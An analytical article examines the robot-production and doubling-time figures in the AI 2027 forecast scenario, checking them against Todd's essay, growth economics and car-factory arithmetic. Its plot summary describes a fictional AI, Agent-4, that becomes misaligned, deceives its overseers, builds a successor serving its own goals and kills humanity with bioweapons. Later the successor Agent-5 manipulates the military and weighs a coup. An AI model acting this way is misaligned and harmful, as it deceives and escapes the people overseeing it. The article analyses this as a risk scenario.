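# The robot production and doubling-time forecasts in AI 2027

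## What AI 2027 is and how to read its growth figures

*AI 2027* is a forecast about artificial intelligence (AI), written as a story with dated events. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published it online on 3 April 2025. The story runs from mid-2025 into the 2030s and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research, improve until they far exceed human ability, and then move into government, the armed forces and industry. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 programme about the group's next scenario, put the readership in the millions and count the US Vice President, JD Vance, among the readers.

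In the AI 2027 story, AI converts existing factories to robot production during 2028, and output reaches a million new robots a month within the year. The resulting robot economy consists of the robots, factories, mines and power plants that AI directs, which mostly build more of themselves. On its own, it would have a doubling time of about a year. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing what kind of forecast AI 2027 is.

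### Authors and method

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of AI 2027. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Dean specialises in forecasting the production and use of AI chips. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, then turned their material into a narrative. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page credits him with the fun parts of the text and the other four with the boring ones, so the robot figures presumably came from those four.

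Much of the scenario's standing comes from Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", which anticipated chatbots, chain-of-thought reasoning (AI models writing out intermediate steps before they answer), American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander lists some of its misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*: the export controls came in 2022, not 2024, and the expected rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen. This is a good record for a forecast made before ChatGPT existed, and a fair reason to take the AI half of the new scenario seriously. It has little bearing on how fast factories can multiply, since none of the listed successes concerns manufacturing.

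Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say in the PDF edition that they wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the following period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times, without aiming at any particular outcome. Over 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work.

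About 25 tabletop exercises also informed the text, though the group's *About Us* page gives the number as more than a dozen, out of over 30 run in all. In each exercise, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out events from April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Some rounds end with an invasion of Taiwan, and a few with a world war. Such exercises can show how governments and companies might react to one another, but they are poorly suited to estimating how quickly a production line can change from cars to robots. The authors also published separate research papers on AI timelines, the speed of AI progress after the first milestones, computing power, security and the goals that AI systems might acquire. The robot economy is covered only in a boxed passage inside the story and some notes.

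The story splits in October 2027. By then OpenBrain's leading system, Agent-4, shows signs of misalignment, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's own interests and wins the government's trust, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to an older and more transparent design, and builds a superintelligence that obeys its overseers, which leaves enormous power with a small committee. The authors wrote the race ending first, as the course of events they found most plausible, and then looked for the most likely path from the same starting point to an outcome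 in which humans stay in control. They found the second ending harder to write, and they recommend neither.

The robot build-up does not depend on the vote, because it happens in both endings. But the supporting box is almost word for word the same in both, so the two versions are not independent estimates.

### A most likely year, and a much wider forecast

AI 2027 is named for the year in which its authors thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across intellectual work in general) was most likely to arrive. That year is the mode of their forecast. Their median, the date by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, was later. The median can be later than the mode when a forecast gives small probabilities to many later years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15%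 in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over the years after that. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

Alexander reported at the launch of AI 2027 that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still working, though 2027 remained the year he thought most likely. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s and also expected automation to go more slowly than in the story. Alexander suggested reading AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four in five of those the team considered possible. In November 2025 the group added a note to the top of the web page to clear up confusion about this, and its forecasts for fully automated coding have since moved later.

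The AI Futures Project calls its forecast through 2026 substantially more grounded than what follows, because up to that point it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 the AI systems in the story speed up the research that produces their successors, so the project bends its trend lines upwards. It gives one year as roughly its median guess for the step from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that surpasses all humans at all tasks, and thinks it plausible that the step goes about five times faster or slower, a range from ten weeks to five years. By October 2027, they write, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The *About Us* page gives April 2027 as the last period that feels to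 them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". In the race ending, robot production reaches a million a month at the end of 2028, some twenty months later.

AI 2027 gives exact numbers for this uncertain period because its authors thought a vague claim about superintelligence finding a way would have taught them little, and because concrete predictions let others check later who was right. This is a reasonable defence of the format. But the precision of "a million a month" comes from the decision to write a concrete story, so readers can't infer from it how narrow the authors' own range was.

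The robot forecast combines a claim about dates (the robots come in 2028) with a claim about speed (once superintelligence exists, industry can expand this fast). If AGI arrives years later than 2027, the dates will be wrong, but the claim about speed would still have to be judged on industrial evidence. The authors note that they would then expect the later steps to take longer too, because slow progress to the first milestone is a sign that the next ones are also hard, so the dates would slip by more than the initial delay.

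### The AI milestones before the robots

Four milestones lead up to the robot economy. The first two precede the committee's vote and so belong to both endings.

| Milestone | Meaning | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 | August 2027 |
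| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 | No date given |
| Superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 |

The first date rests on a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can handle. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, an AI in March 2027 could succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person years. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* combines this trend with estimates of the gap between METR's test tasks and real work, and finds a substantial chance of a superhuman coder in 2027. The forecast assumes no great catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply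 disruption.

AI 2027 calculates its later dates in two steps. For each gap between milestones, it estimates how long human researchers alone would need to cross it, then shortens that time according to how much AI labour would speed up the research. In the story, AI multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by 4 in March 2027, by 10 in June and by 50 in September. At a factor of 50, a gap that would take humans ten years takes about ten weeks. The slowdown ending reaches superintelligence four months later than the race ending because the company gives up a system that speeds up research 70-fold for a safer one that manages 20-fold, and then has to regain the lost speed.

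All this happens before robots matter, and the order is deliberate. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, distinguishes two bottlenecks that sceptics expect to hold back an AI-driven transformation. The first is a shortage of computing power, which slows AI progress itself. The second slows the automation of the economy, because factories take time to build and regulations stand in the way. Someone who takes both seriously expects gradual change over decades, in which slightly better AI automates slightly more of the economy, including chip factories, and this in turn leads to slightly better AI. *AI 2027* rejects the first bottleneck because smarter researchers get more out of the same computers. Superintelligence therefore arrives while factories are still ordinary, and the robot figures estimate how far it could then overcome the second bottleneck. A reader who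 doubts the AI milestones has no reason to expect the robots in 2028, but a reader who accepts every date in the table can still doubt the robot forecast.

### Doubling times and orders of magnitude

A quantity that grows with a constant doubling time follows the formula

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the amount at the start, t the time elapsed, T the doubling time in the same units, and N(t) the amount at time t. Take a group of factories that begins with 1,000 robots and has a doubling time of one year. It has 2,000 robots after one year, 4,000 after two and 8,000 after three. With a doubling time of six months the same three years hold six doublings, and the total comes to 64,000. Halving the doubling time thus multiplies the result by eight here, and by more the longer the growth continues. For comparison with ordinary economic statistics, a doubling time of twenty years, which the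 authors take as typical of the modern human economy, corresponds to growth of about 3.5% a year. A doubling time of one year is growth of 100% a year.

A million robots a month is a rate of production, whereas the doubling time describes the growth of the whole robot economy, and you can't work out one from the other. Factories that made a million robots every month and never expanded would have made 12 million after one year, 24 million after two and 48 million after four, so each doubling would take twice as long as the last. The doubling time stays short only if the factories themselves multiply. With a doubling time of one year, a million robots a month becomes two million a month after one year and four million a month after two. The formula also assumes that the doubling time, T, stays fixed, but the authors think it could eventually become much shorter as the robots and factories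 improve.

AI 2027 also uses orders of magnitude, which are factors of ten. Two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100. Half an order is a factor of about 3.2, because 3.2 times 3.2 is about ten, and 1.5 orders are a factor of about 32. The AI Futures Project applies the term to growth in a note to the race ending: if the present economy doubles every twenty years, growth one order of magnitude faster means a doubling in two years, and growth two orders faster means a doubling in 0.2 years. In the story, economic growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders over a few years. Twenty years divided by 32 gives a doubling time of roughly seven and a half months. That is shorter than the one year that the AI Futures Project assigns to a robot economy relying only on its own output, but the project expects trade with the human economy to bring the figure below a year. A doubling time of exactly one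 year would be an acceleration of 1.3 orders.

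## Estimates of how fast robots could multiply, before April 2025

In January 2025, three months before the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published the essay *How quickly could robots scale up?* in his newsletter and shared it on the online forum LessWrong. Todd (2025) supposed that robots had become able to do many physical jobs and asked how long mass production would then take. He thought robots at the time barely had the dexterity of a toddler.

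### Converting the car industry by weight

Todd measured industrial capacity in kilograms. The world's car makers produce about 90 million cars a year, and he put the average car at 1,500 kg and a humanoid robot at 80 kg. He then assumed that the industry would lose half its capacity in the switch:

90 million × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg × 0.5 ≈ 840 million robots a year

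Todd rounded this up to a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. He got the billion from the weights, but based the five years on a loose comparison with the Second World War, when car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years. He did not work through the steps of refitting a plant, and asked readers who knew manufacturing how feasible it was.

Todd argued that factory owners would convert because the robots would be so cheap to run. He started from humanoids that cost about $100,000 each, with perhaps 10,000 made a year, and assumed that unit costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, as they did for solar power. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would bring the price down to roughly $10,000. The result depends heavily on the 20%. Todd gives a range of 5% to 40% across industries, and over ten doublings those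 rates would bring the price to about $60,000 and $600 respectively. He then estimated an eventual price of $2,000, on the basis that a humanoid uses a tenth of a car's materials, with some allowance for the difficulty of making parts for fine movement. Running costs would be under $1 an hour and plausibly under $0.20. At that price, he thought demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year.

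Once car factories have been converted, further growth needs new ones. Todd noted that Tesla can build one of its very large plants in about two years, and that many big companies have sustained growth of around 30% a year, a doubling time of about 2.6 years. Tesla has had many years in which its car output doubled. But even if output doubled every year, an industry starting at 10,000 robots a year would need about 17 years to reach a billion. Nearly all the speed in Todd's estimate therefore comes from converting existing factories. He guessed that a build-up directed by superintelligence would be 2 to 10 times faster than anything in the historical record.

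### The wartime comparison and the factor of five

The comments on the LessWrong version, *Once robots can do physical jobs*, are closer to AI 2027's reasoning than the essay is. One commenter glanced at wartime data and concluded that combat aircraft output had risen tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. They guessed that if people without superintelligence treated robots as the key to winning a war, they could raise production from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year in five years.

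This guess does not follow from the commenter's own reading of the war. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years takes tenfold growth every year. Two years of tenfold growth and three of doubling would give 10,000 × 100 × 8, or 8 million robots a year, less than a hundredth of the target. Todd made the point more mildly in his reply, noting that wartime industry had not quite managed tenfold growth for five years running.

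The commenter then imagined a superintelligence in charge, with the government waiving red tape. The superintelligence would absorb two decades of data from companies such as Tesla and Boston Dynamics and, within a week, produce a plan for refitting existing factories to make about a million robots a year. The plan would take six months to carry out. The commenter expected a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence, five times as fast as they had estimated for humans alone. As evidence, they said that Elon Musk's SpaceX seemed to move about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin, and concluded that the bottlenecks in heavy industry can't be as tight as sceptics suppose. Two companies in one business can progress at very different speeds, but the comparison doesn't show how much faster SpaceX could have gone, and neither company was refitting car plants.

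Todd agreed that something like another fivefold speed-up sounded plausible. A commenter then suggested a general way to estimate a lower bound, which was to take the speed at which humans have done comparable things, as in the wartime build-up, and multiply it by a factor such as five to account for superintelligence. For the upper bound, the commenter pointed to a story about nanotechnology by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which the laws of physics and biology set the limit.

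AI 2027 uses the same factor of five for factory conversion. The comments also share the scenario's wartime comparison, its waived red tape and its superintelligence directing every stage. One of the scenario's authors may well have written them, though the resemblance doesn't prove it. If so, the thread offers no independent support for the fivefold figure, only an earlier and more candid version of the same guess. The commenter gave a fivefold speed-up as the slowest pace to expect, whereas the AI Futures Project presents it as a reasonable guess that already allows for bottlenecks. The scenario's output is also far lower, at a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, which is about one eightieth of the commenter's billion.

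### What readers objected to

Several objections concerned the use of weight as a measure. Humanoids have many more motors and joints per kilogram than cars, so each kilogram needs more machine time. Todd agreed that he should have halved his figure for this, but said it hardly mattered because the estimate was meant to be right only to within a factor of ten. When a reader pointed out that people would still want cars, he similarly replied that converting half the plants would still yield half a billion robots a year.

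A reader of Todd's newsletter went further and argued that the final factory rarely limits production. Whole regions of suppliers surround a large car plant, and a shortage of one part can shut it down. The reader thought a humanoid was less like an electric car than a surgical robot or a chamber for making semiconductors, which costs about $3 million, and said workers still build such machines by hand. The reader expected the move from the laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. A commenter in the LessWrong thread disagreed, arguing that Tesla already builds a humanoid, that cars and humanoids share batteries, chips, motors and sensors, and that the required tolerances seem similar. The commenter also argued that a robot good enough for factory work could be crude. It might wear out after a year, work at half speed at some tasks, and stay plugged into the wall. The two sides disagree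 mainly about how good a robot must be before it is worth making by the million, and neither offered measurements.

Raw materials looked like a harder limit. Todd repeated a suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production. At that ratio, AI 2027's 12 million robots a year would need about 12% of current production, if their batteries are of similar size. Lithium would therefore not stop the scenario's first year of robot production, but it could limit production after a few doublings.

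Another commenter noted that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, and estimated that its maintenance would cost more than twice its purchase price. Todd conceded that his hardware cost estimates might be too low by a factor of two. Wear matters less for growth than for cost. If output doubles every year and each robot lasts three years, the number of robots that wear out in a given year is only an eighth of the number built that year.

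The most direct estimate of a doubling time came from a commenter who had considered a small robot that builds copies of itself. Most manufacturing processes speed up in proportion as the machines shrink, so the commenter imagined robots a quarter of the usual size working four times as fast, and arrived at a doubling time of five weeks. They still put a billion robots on the order of five years away. Growing from one robot to about a billion takes thirty doublings, or just under three years at that pace, which leaves some room for delay. A very short doubling time can therefore lead to much the same date as Todd's conversion of car plants, because the growth starts from almost nothing.

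One reader thought Todd had left out the main source of growth, robots building robot factories. Todd doubted that this would matter much early on, when there are plenty of human workers to hire, but expected it to matter later, when workers run short. In AI 2027, displaced workers likewise move into the special economic zones first, and robots take over as they multiply.

### The growth literature that AI 2027 cites

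In its box on the robot economy, the AI Futures Project calls the literature nascent. It refers readers to three works, all of which approach the question through economic growth, and does not cite Todd.

The oldest source is a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether gross world product, the combined output of all countries, could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100, which he called explosive growth. His summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), converted growth rates into doubling times. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two to three years.

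Davidson starts from the past 10,000 years, over which growth sped up enormously. Output depends on labour, capital (tools, machines and buildings) and technology. For most of that history, a rise in output increased all three, since more food fed more people, who made more tools and had more ideas. If an economy doubles both its workers and its tools, its output roughly doubles. If its technology has also improved, output more than doubles, and the next round of growth is faster. But when birth rates fell in richer countries, extra output no longer led to extra workers, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. With AI that can do human work, extra output would again add to the workforce, because an economy can turn its output into more AI systems and robots.

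In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson built a simple model in which output grows by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence and by around 40% a year after it. At the faster rate, output doubles about every two years.

Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the debate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Its researchers also defined explosive growth as growth about ten times faster than today's, which would double output every two to three years. They identified three possible causes: AI workers could restore the increasing returns that Davidson described, the number of AI workers could itself grow very fast, and automating many jobs within a short period could produce a large one-off jump in output. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted. The questions they left open include how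 strictly governments would regulate AI and how tightly physical bottlenecks would limit production. AI 2027 assumes that governments waive red tape in the special economic zones, but its robot forecast still depends on how tight the physical bottlenecks are.

Robots matter to this literature because software alone may not cause explosive growth. Epoch researcher Ege Erdil said in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* that automating every remote job would raise output significantly but probably would not cause explosive growth, because most jobs involve physical work.

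The AI Futures Project recommends the third work most warmly, and says it basically agrees with the section on an "industrial explosion". The work is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should handle advanced AI. Its central claim is that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. The industrial explosion is the last in a chain of feedback loops. AI improves AI, the improved AI speeds up technology in general, and better technology produces better robots. Those robots then build more robots, as *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the last loop. The paper came out on 11 March 2025, about three weeks before AI 2027, so unless the AI Futures Project saw drafts, it probably confirmed the project's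 views more than it shaped them. Forethought's later paper *The industrial explosion* refers readers to Todd for estimates.

These works come from a small circle of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be. Open Philanthropy funded Epoch's review, and Epoch's researchers thanked Davidson for comments. They also thanked the researcher Carl Shulman. According to the text accompanying Todd's essay on LessWrong, people who follow Shulman would find little new in the essay.

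### From growth theory to a robot forecast

The growth literature gave the AI Futures Project a reason to expect that growth could speed up sharply once machines replace workers, and the scenario's argument uses Davidson's history of accelerating growth. But the 30% growth rate is a threshold for calling growth explosive and doesn't measure how fast factories can copy themselves. In the scenario, the robot economy grows much faster than that, at 100% a year, but world output does not.

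A standard textbook model shows what was missing. Suppose robots do all the work, so that yearly output is a × K, where K is the stock of robots, factories and other equipment, and a is the output that each unit of that stock produces in a year. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, and wear is small enough to ignore, the doubling time in years is

T ≈ 0.69 ÷ (s × a)

If a were 0.3, a value made up for illustration, and all output went back into growth (s = 1), the economy would double in 2.3 years. Doubling in one year requires a to be about 0.7, which means the equipment must produce about 70% of its own value every year. Growth theory explains why a shortage of workers would no longer limit such an economy, but the value of a depends on engineering.

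The AI Futures Project therefore had to supply this value itself, along with the date of the conversion, its pace in months and the mix of machines it would produce. To estimate how fast factories could reproduce themselves, it used weight, as Todd had, comparing the weight of a car plant with that of the cars it produces each year.

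## The robot figures in the two endings

The AI Futures Project turned these estimates into a few numbers in the story, alongside many descriptions without numbers. The slowdown ending has two production figures, 100,000 and a million robots a month, both in a passage set in February 2028. The race ending has one production figure, also a million a month, and one doubling time. The table lists the robot details in each ending, with the arrival of superintelligence for reference.

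| Date | Slowdown ending | Race ending |
|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | Tesla and other companies have made large fleets of robots | – |
| December 2027 | – | Superintelligence arrives |
| February 2028 | The US and China announce special economic zones. Converting 10% of US car factories "might" yield 100,000 robots a month. Projection for mid-year: a million a month | – |
| April 2028 | Superintelligence arrives | – |
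| May 2028 | The zones are running. New robots match or exceed human dexterity in most types of movement | – |
| June 2028 | Factories around the world run day and night with newly recruited human workers | – |
| Mid-2028 | Date of the projected million a month | Zones appear in the story, with AI as central planner |
| September 2028 | The arms build-up has slowed | – |
| October 2028 | Exponential growth in robots and factories continues | – |
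| End of 2028 | – | A million new robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster with trade |
| 2029 | Robots become commonplace | Both countries have swarms of insect-sized and bird-sized drones |
| Late 2029 | – | Robots and factories overcrowd the zones, and new zones open around the world |
| Early 2030 | – | The robot economy fills the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean |
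| Mid-2030 | – | Factories and solar panels have spread over prairies and icecaps. Drones kill the survivors of the AI's biological attack |

The least firm of the robot figures is 100,000 a month. AI 2027 starts from American car output of about a million a month and supposes that someone bought a tenth of the car factories and converted them, which "might" make 100,000 robots a month possible. OpenBrain begins to do this, but the story never returns to the figure or gives a month when output reaches it.

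In the slowdown ending, the figure of a million robots a month is a projection made in February. AI 2027 doesn't identify who makes it or later report whether it came true. The zones are running in May and growth continues in October, but both statements are consistent with production reaching a million a month in either July or December. Only in the race ending does AI 2027 say that production reaches that rate, by the end of 2028.

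The doubling time of about a year also comes from the race ending's story. It applies to zones without trade, and AI 2027 gives no figure for how much trade would shorten it. In a note, the AI Futures Project expects the effect of trade to be huge at first, when the young robot economy depends on outside shipments and has plenty of existing equipment to cannibalise. It expects the effect to shrink as the robot economy learns to make its own supplies and comes to need more than people can deliver. The slowdown ending's story gives no doubling time, only "exponential growth" and the box that both endings share.

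Neither ending of AI 2027 gives a robots-per-month figure for any year after 2028, and neither gives a total for the robots in existence. Any 2029 output figure quoted from AI 2027 is an extrapolation from the million-per-month figure at some assumed rate. The endings describe later events in terms of space filling up, such as the crowded zones of late 2029 and the occupied ocean of early 2030, and these descriptions are hard to convert into numbers.

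The slowdown ending's statement that robots become commonplace in 2029 is easier to check for rough consistency. If output reached a million a month in mid-2028 and stayed there, factories would have made about 18 million robots by the end of 2029. If output doubled every year, they would have made about 32 million. Either total could make robots a familiar sight if most of them moved around among people, but the authors' account of what they are counting makes that doubtful.

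### What the million includes

The million "units" in the February passage are the total across all the new kinds of robot, according to a note. The passage lists general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. In the May passage, most of the new robots are for factories and construction sites, but many are weapons (drones and missiles of many shapes and sizes). The Pentagon has priority for the output, though the robot army is still much smaller than human armies.

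AI 2027 adds in a note that many of the machines for factories and construction sites are immobile and are better described as machine tools or laboratory equipment. Its examples are metal 3D printers that can make tiny objects far more precisely than today's printers, and new chemical processes that extract useful materials from ore more cheaply. A printer can plausibly count as one unit in a monthly total, but it is hard to see how a chemical process could.

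*AI 2027* does not divide the million among these types, and the forecast's difficulty depends almost entirely on the division. American factories already make about a million cars a month, so an industry that built only self-driving cars would reach a million robots a month without making a humanoid. Counting drones would make the target even easier to reach. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, the world made about 16 million drones in 2025, more than a million a month, but only about 16,000 humanoids. A million humanoids a month would be about 750 times that year's rate.

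AI 2027 probably means neither extreme. It mentions new kinds of robot, and its May passage describes abilities that only versatile machines would need. The new robots pass a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which is to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Large AIs in data centres control the robots over the internet, which makes them smarter than humans. Without a connection, they rely on smaller onboard AIs that can handle most simple jobs. These details suggest a mix with a good share of machines that can do manual work, though how large a share is unclear. The million can't be compared machine for machine with Todd's billion a year, which consisted only of 80 kg humanoids.

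Harms (2025), in the LessWrong post *Thoughts on AI 2027*, thought the scenario emphasized humanoid robots too much, since billions of human-shaped workers who follow instructions well already exist. Harms expected other shapes to dominate, perhaps smaller bodies with long, extendible arms. The note on immobile machines partly answers this, because it shows that *AI 2027* does not forecast a mainly humanoid workforce. The scenario also relies heavily on the human workers Harms had in mind. In May 2028, AIs watch every factory worker through cameras and explain exactly how to install each piece of equipment, and there are too few robots to take everybody's job. People therefore do much of the work of the first expansion in both endings.

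### Which country's robots

The million robots in the slowdown ending probably refers to US production. The figure comes right after the one for American car output and OpenBrain's move to convert American factories, although China announces its own zones at the same time. The race ending is less clear. The AI Futures Project says that both America and China create networks of zones, and a few sentences later that "they" are producing a million new robots a month by the end of the year.

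The most natural reading is that "they" means the two countries' zones together, which would put American output at 500,000 robots a month if the total were split evenly. The sentence could also mean a million in each country, for a world total of two million, or "they" could loosely mean American industry. Nothing else in the ending settles the matter, and the PDF edition has the same wording. Comparing the forecast with real output in 2028 requires choosing one of these readings, and the choice changes the American figure by a factor of two.

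### The later superintelligence and the earlier robots

The slowdown ending reaches superintelligence four months later than the race ending but is projected to reach a million robots a month about six months sooner, which seems backwards. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and production reaches a million robots a month about twelve months later. In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and the projected million a month comes in mid-2028, only two or three months later.

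The AI Futures Project does not explain this in either ending or in the notes to them. The projection may have failed, with output in the slowdown ending reaching a million later than people in the story had hoped. Nothing in the text suggests this or rules it out.

The two endings are much more alike when the time is counted from the zones. In the slowdown ending, the President decides in February to try to beat China outright, both countries announce their zones, and the projected million follows four or five months later. In the race ending, the zones first appear in a passage set in mid-2028, after Agent-5 has persuaded the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the million follows about six months after that. AI 2027 doesn't give the date those zones opened, so the real gap could be longer. On this reading, the switch to robots takes roughly half a year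 in both endings, and it happens earlier in the slowdown ending because the government starts sooner.

This reading fits the text best, but it means that the conversion in the slowdown ending would begin two months before superintelligence exists. The leading system in February, Safer-3, is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and its superintelligent successor, Safer-4, arrives in April. Yet the AI Futures Project defends the unusual speed of the February projection on the ground that almost a million superintelligences are directing the process from top to bottom. The story has 400,000 copies of Safer-3 in February and almost half a million superhuman researchers in April. The AI Futures Project may have intended the projection to allow for the better AI that was coming. If it didn't, a large part of the fivefold speed-up has to come from an AI weaker than the one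 it uses to justify the speed-up.

Other explanations are weaker. Agent-5, the race ending's AI, might be more cautious, and a note says that it cares much more about reliability than speed. But the note is about the risk of an open coup and a delay of a few years in colonising space. AI 2027 doesn't connect it to factories, and Agent-5 promises the military a whole set of new weapons within a few months. A shortage of AI workers can't be the reason, since 400,000 copies of Agent-5 are at work in November 2027, as many as there are copies of Safer-3 three months later.

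The mismatch may also be an accident of drafting. The team wrote the slowdown ending second and revised it several times, and could easily have changed the dates of the AI milestones without updating the robot figures. It reused the box on the robot economy almost unchanged.

Kokotajlo's later remarks are closer to the faster pace. Rodriguez, introducing Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, says he expects superintelligent systems to create a robot economy "in months". The introduction also describes converting all car factories, whereas the slowdown ending begins by converting a tenth of America's. This summary gives no output figures, so it can't show which ending's pace he would now prefer.

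At a doubling time of one year, six months of growth multiplies output by about 1.4, which is small compared with the uncertainty in AI 2027 about how fast factories can change over at all. The order of events matters more for testing the forecast. In both endings, a government waives its rules in special zones and lets AI plan the factories before robots arrive in large numbers. A world that had superintelligence in 2028 but no such zones could therefore miss the million-robot figure without showing that AI 2027 was wrong about how fast factories could have changed over.

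## How the scenario reaches a million robots a month

The slowdown ending bases its robot figures for February 2028 on American car output. If the country builds about a million cars a month, converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The projection for mid-2028 is a million robots a month.

Multiplication is enough to reach 100,000 robots a month, but AI 2027 gives no calculation for the tenfold rise to a million over the next four months or so. The AI Futures Project defends this speed by comparison with the Second World War, and assumes that superintelligent managers could convert industry about five times faster than happened then.

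### Buying a tenth of the car industry

The car figure is slightly high. US plants assembled roughly 10.5 million vehicles a year in 2023 and 2024, or nearly 900,000 a month, and most were pickups, SUVs and vans. An error of about a tenth hardly matters, because the later steps are much more uncertain.

Paying for the factories is the easiest step. OpenBrain is by then worth $10 trillion, so half a percent of its equity is $50 billion. The AI Futures Project says that a fraction of a percent would be enough, that factory owners expect huge profits and are eager to become partners, and that OpenBrain has the government behind it. Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined. An AI company worth $10 trillion could afford the plants, but the buildings, machines, trained staff and supply contracts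 it bought would all be set up for cars.

The scenario then converts car capacity to robot capacity one for one. The AI Futures Project gives no argument for this ratio, though it is a reasonable first guess for the assembly line itself. A modern line finishes about one car a minute because engineers have divided the work among hundreds of stations that each take about a minute, and they could divide robot assembly the same way. At one robot a minute, a line that never stopped would make about 43,000 robots a month, so a million a month would need at least 23 such lines, which is fewer than the American car industry already has.

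### The missing factor of ten

On this one-for-one basis, making a million robots a month would take the whole American car industry. Every plant would have to stop making cars and convert within months. But in the story, OpenBrain begins with a tenth of the plants, and neither ending mentions the rest.

Weight gives a very different answer. The AI Futures Project puts a Tesla at about two tons, so a tenth of the industry handles this much material:

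100,000 cars × 2,000 kg = 200 million kg a month

200 million kg ÷ 65 kg ≈ 3.1 million humanoids a month

This assumes a humanoid weighs 65 kg, about as much as a fairly light adult. By this measure, the converted tenth of the industry could make three million robots a month, and about 3% of the industry would be enough to make a million. The two measures differ by a factor of about 30.

Todd's version of the weight method, with its lighter cars, heavier robots and allowance for lost capacity, gives an in-between result of about 940,000 robots a month from the same 100,000 cars. This is close to the scenario's million and may be where the figure came from. Alexander referred readers of Astral Codex Ten to Todd's essay for the final calculations of how many robots factories could make and when. If the team got 100,000 by counting one robot per car and a million by converting by weight, the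 tenfold rise would need no more factories, only time for the converted ones to reach full speed. But the AI Futures Project doesn't explain the figure this way, and with inputs this rough the match could easily be a coincidence.

Neither measure shows how many robots a car plant could make, because a car plant makes little of what goes into a robot. Its largest machines press sheet steel into panels, weld the panels into bodies and paint them, and a humanoid needs hardly any of that work. Much of a humanoid's weight, and most of the difficulty of building one, is in the joints. Each joint needs a strong motor, a precise gearbox and position sensors in a package small enough to fit an elbow. If each humanoid had 30 powered joints, making a million robots a month would take 30 million of these units a month. Cars contain dozens of small motors, for windows, seats and wipers, but these can't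 do sustained heavy lifting. Converting car plants would therefore add little robot output unless the makers of motors and gearboxes expanded just as fast.

Batteries would be easier to supply. A million humanoids with 2 kilowatt-hour batteries would need about as many cells as 33,000 electric cars with 60 kilowatt-hour batteries. The onboard chips could also be modest, since large AIs in data centres do most of the thinking in the scenario. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the parts and materials in robots and cars are "probably similar". That is fair for batteries, wiring and metal, but the resemblance is weakest in the joints, which are the most likely bottleneck.

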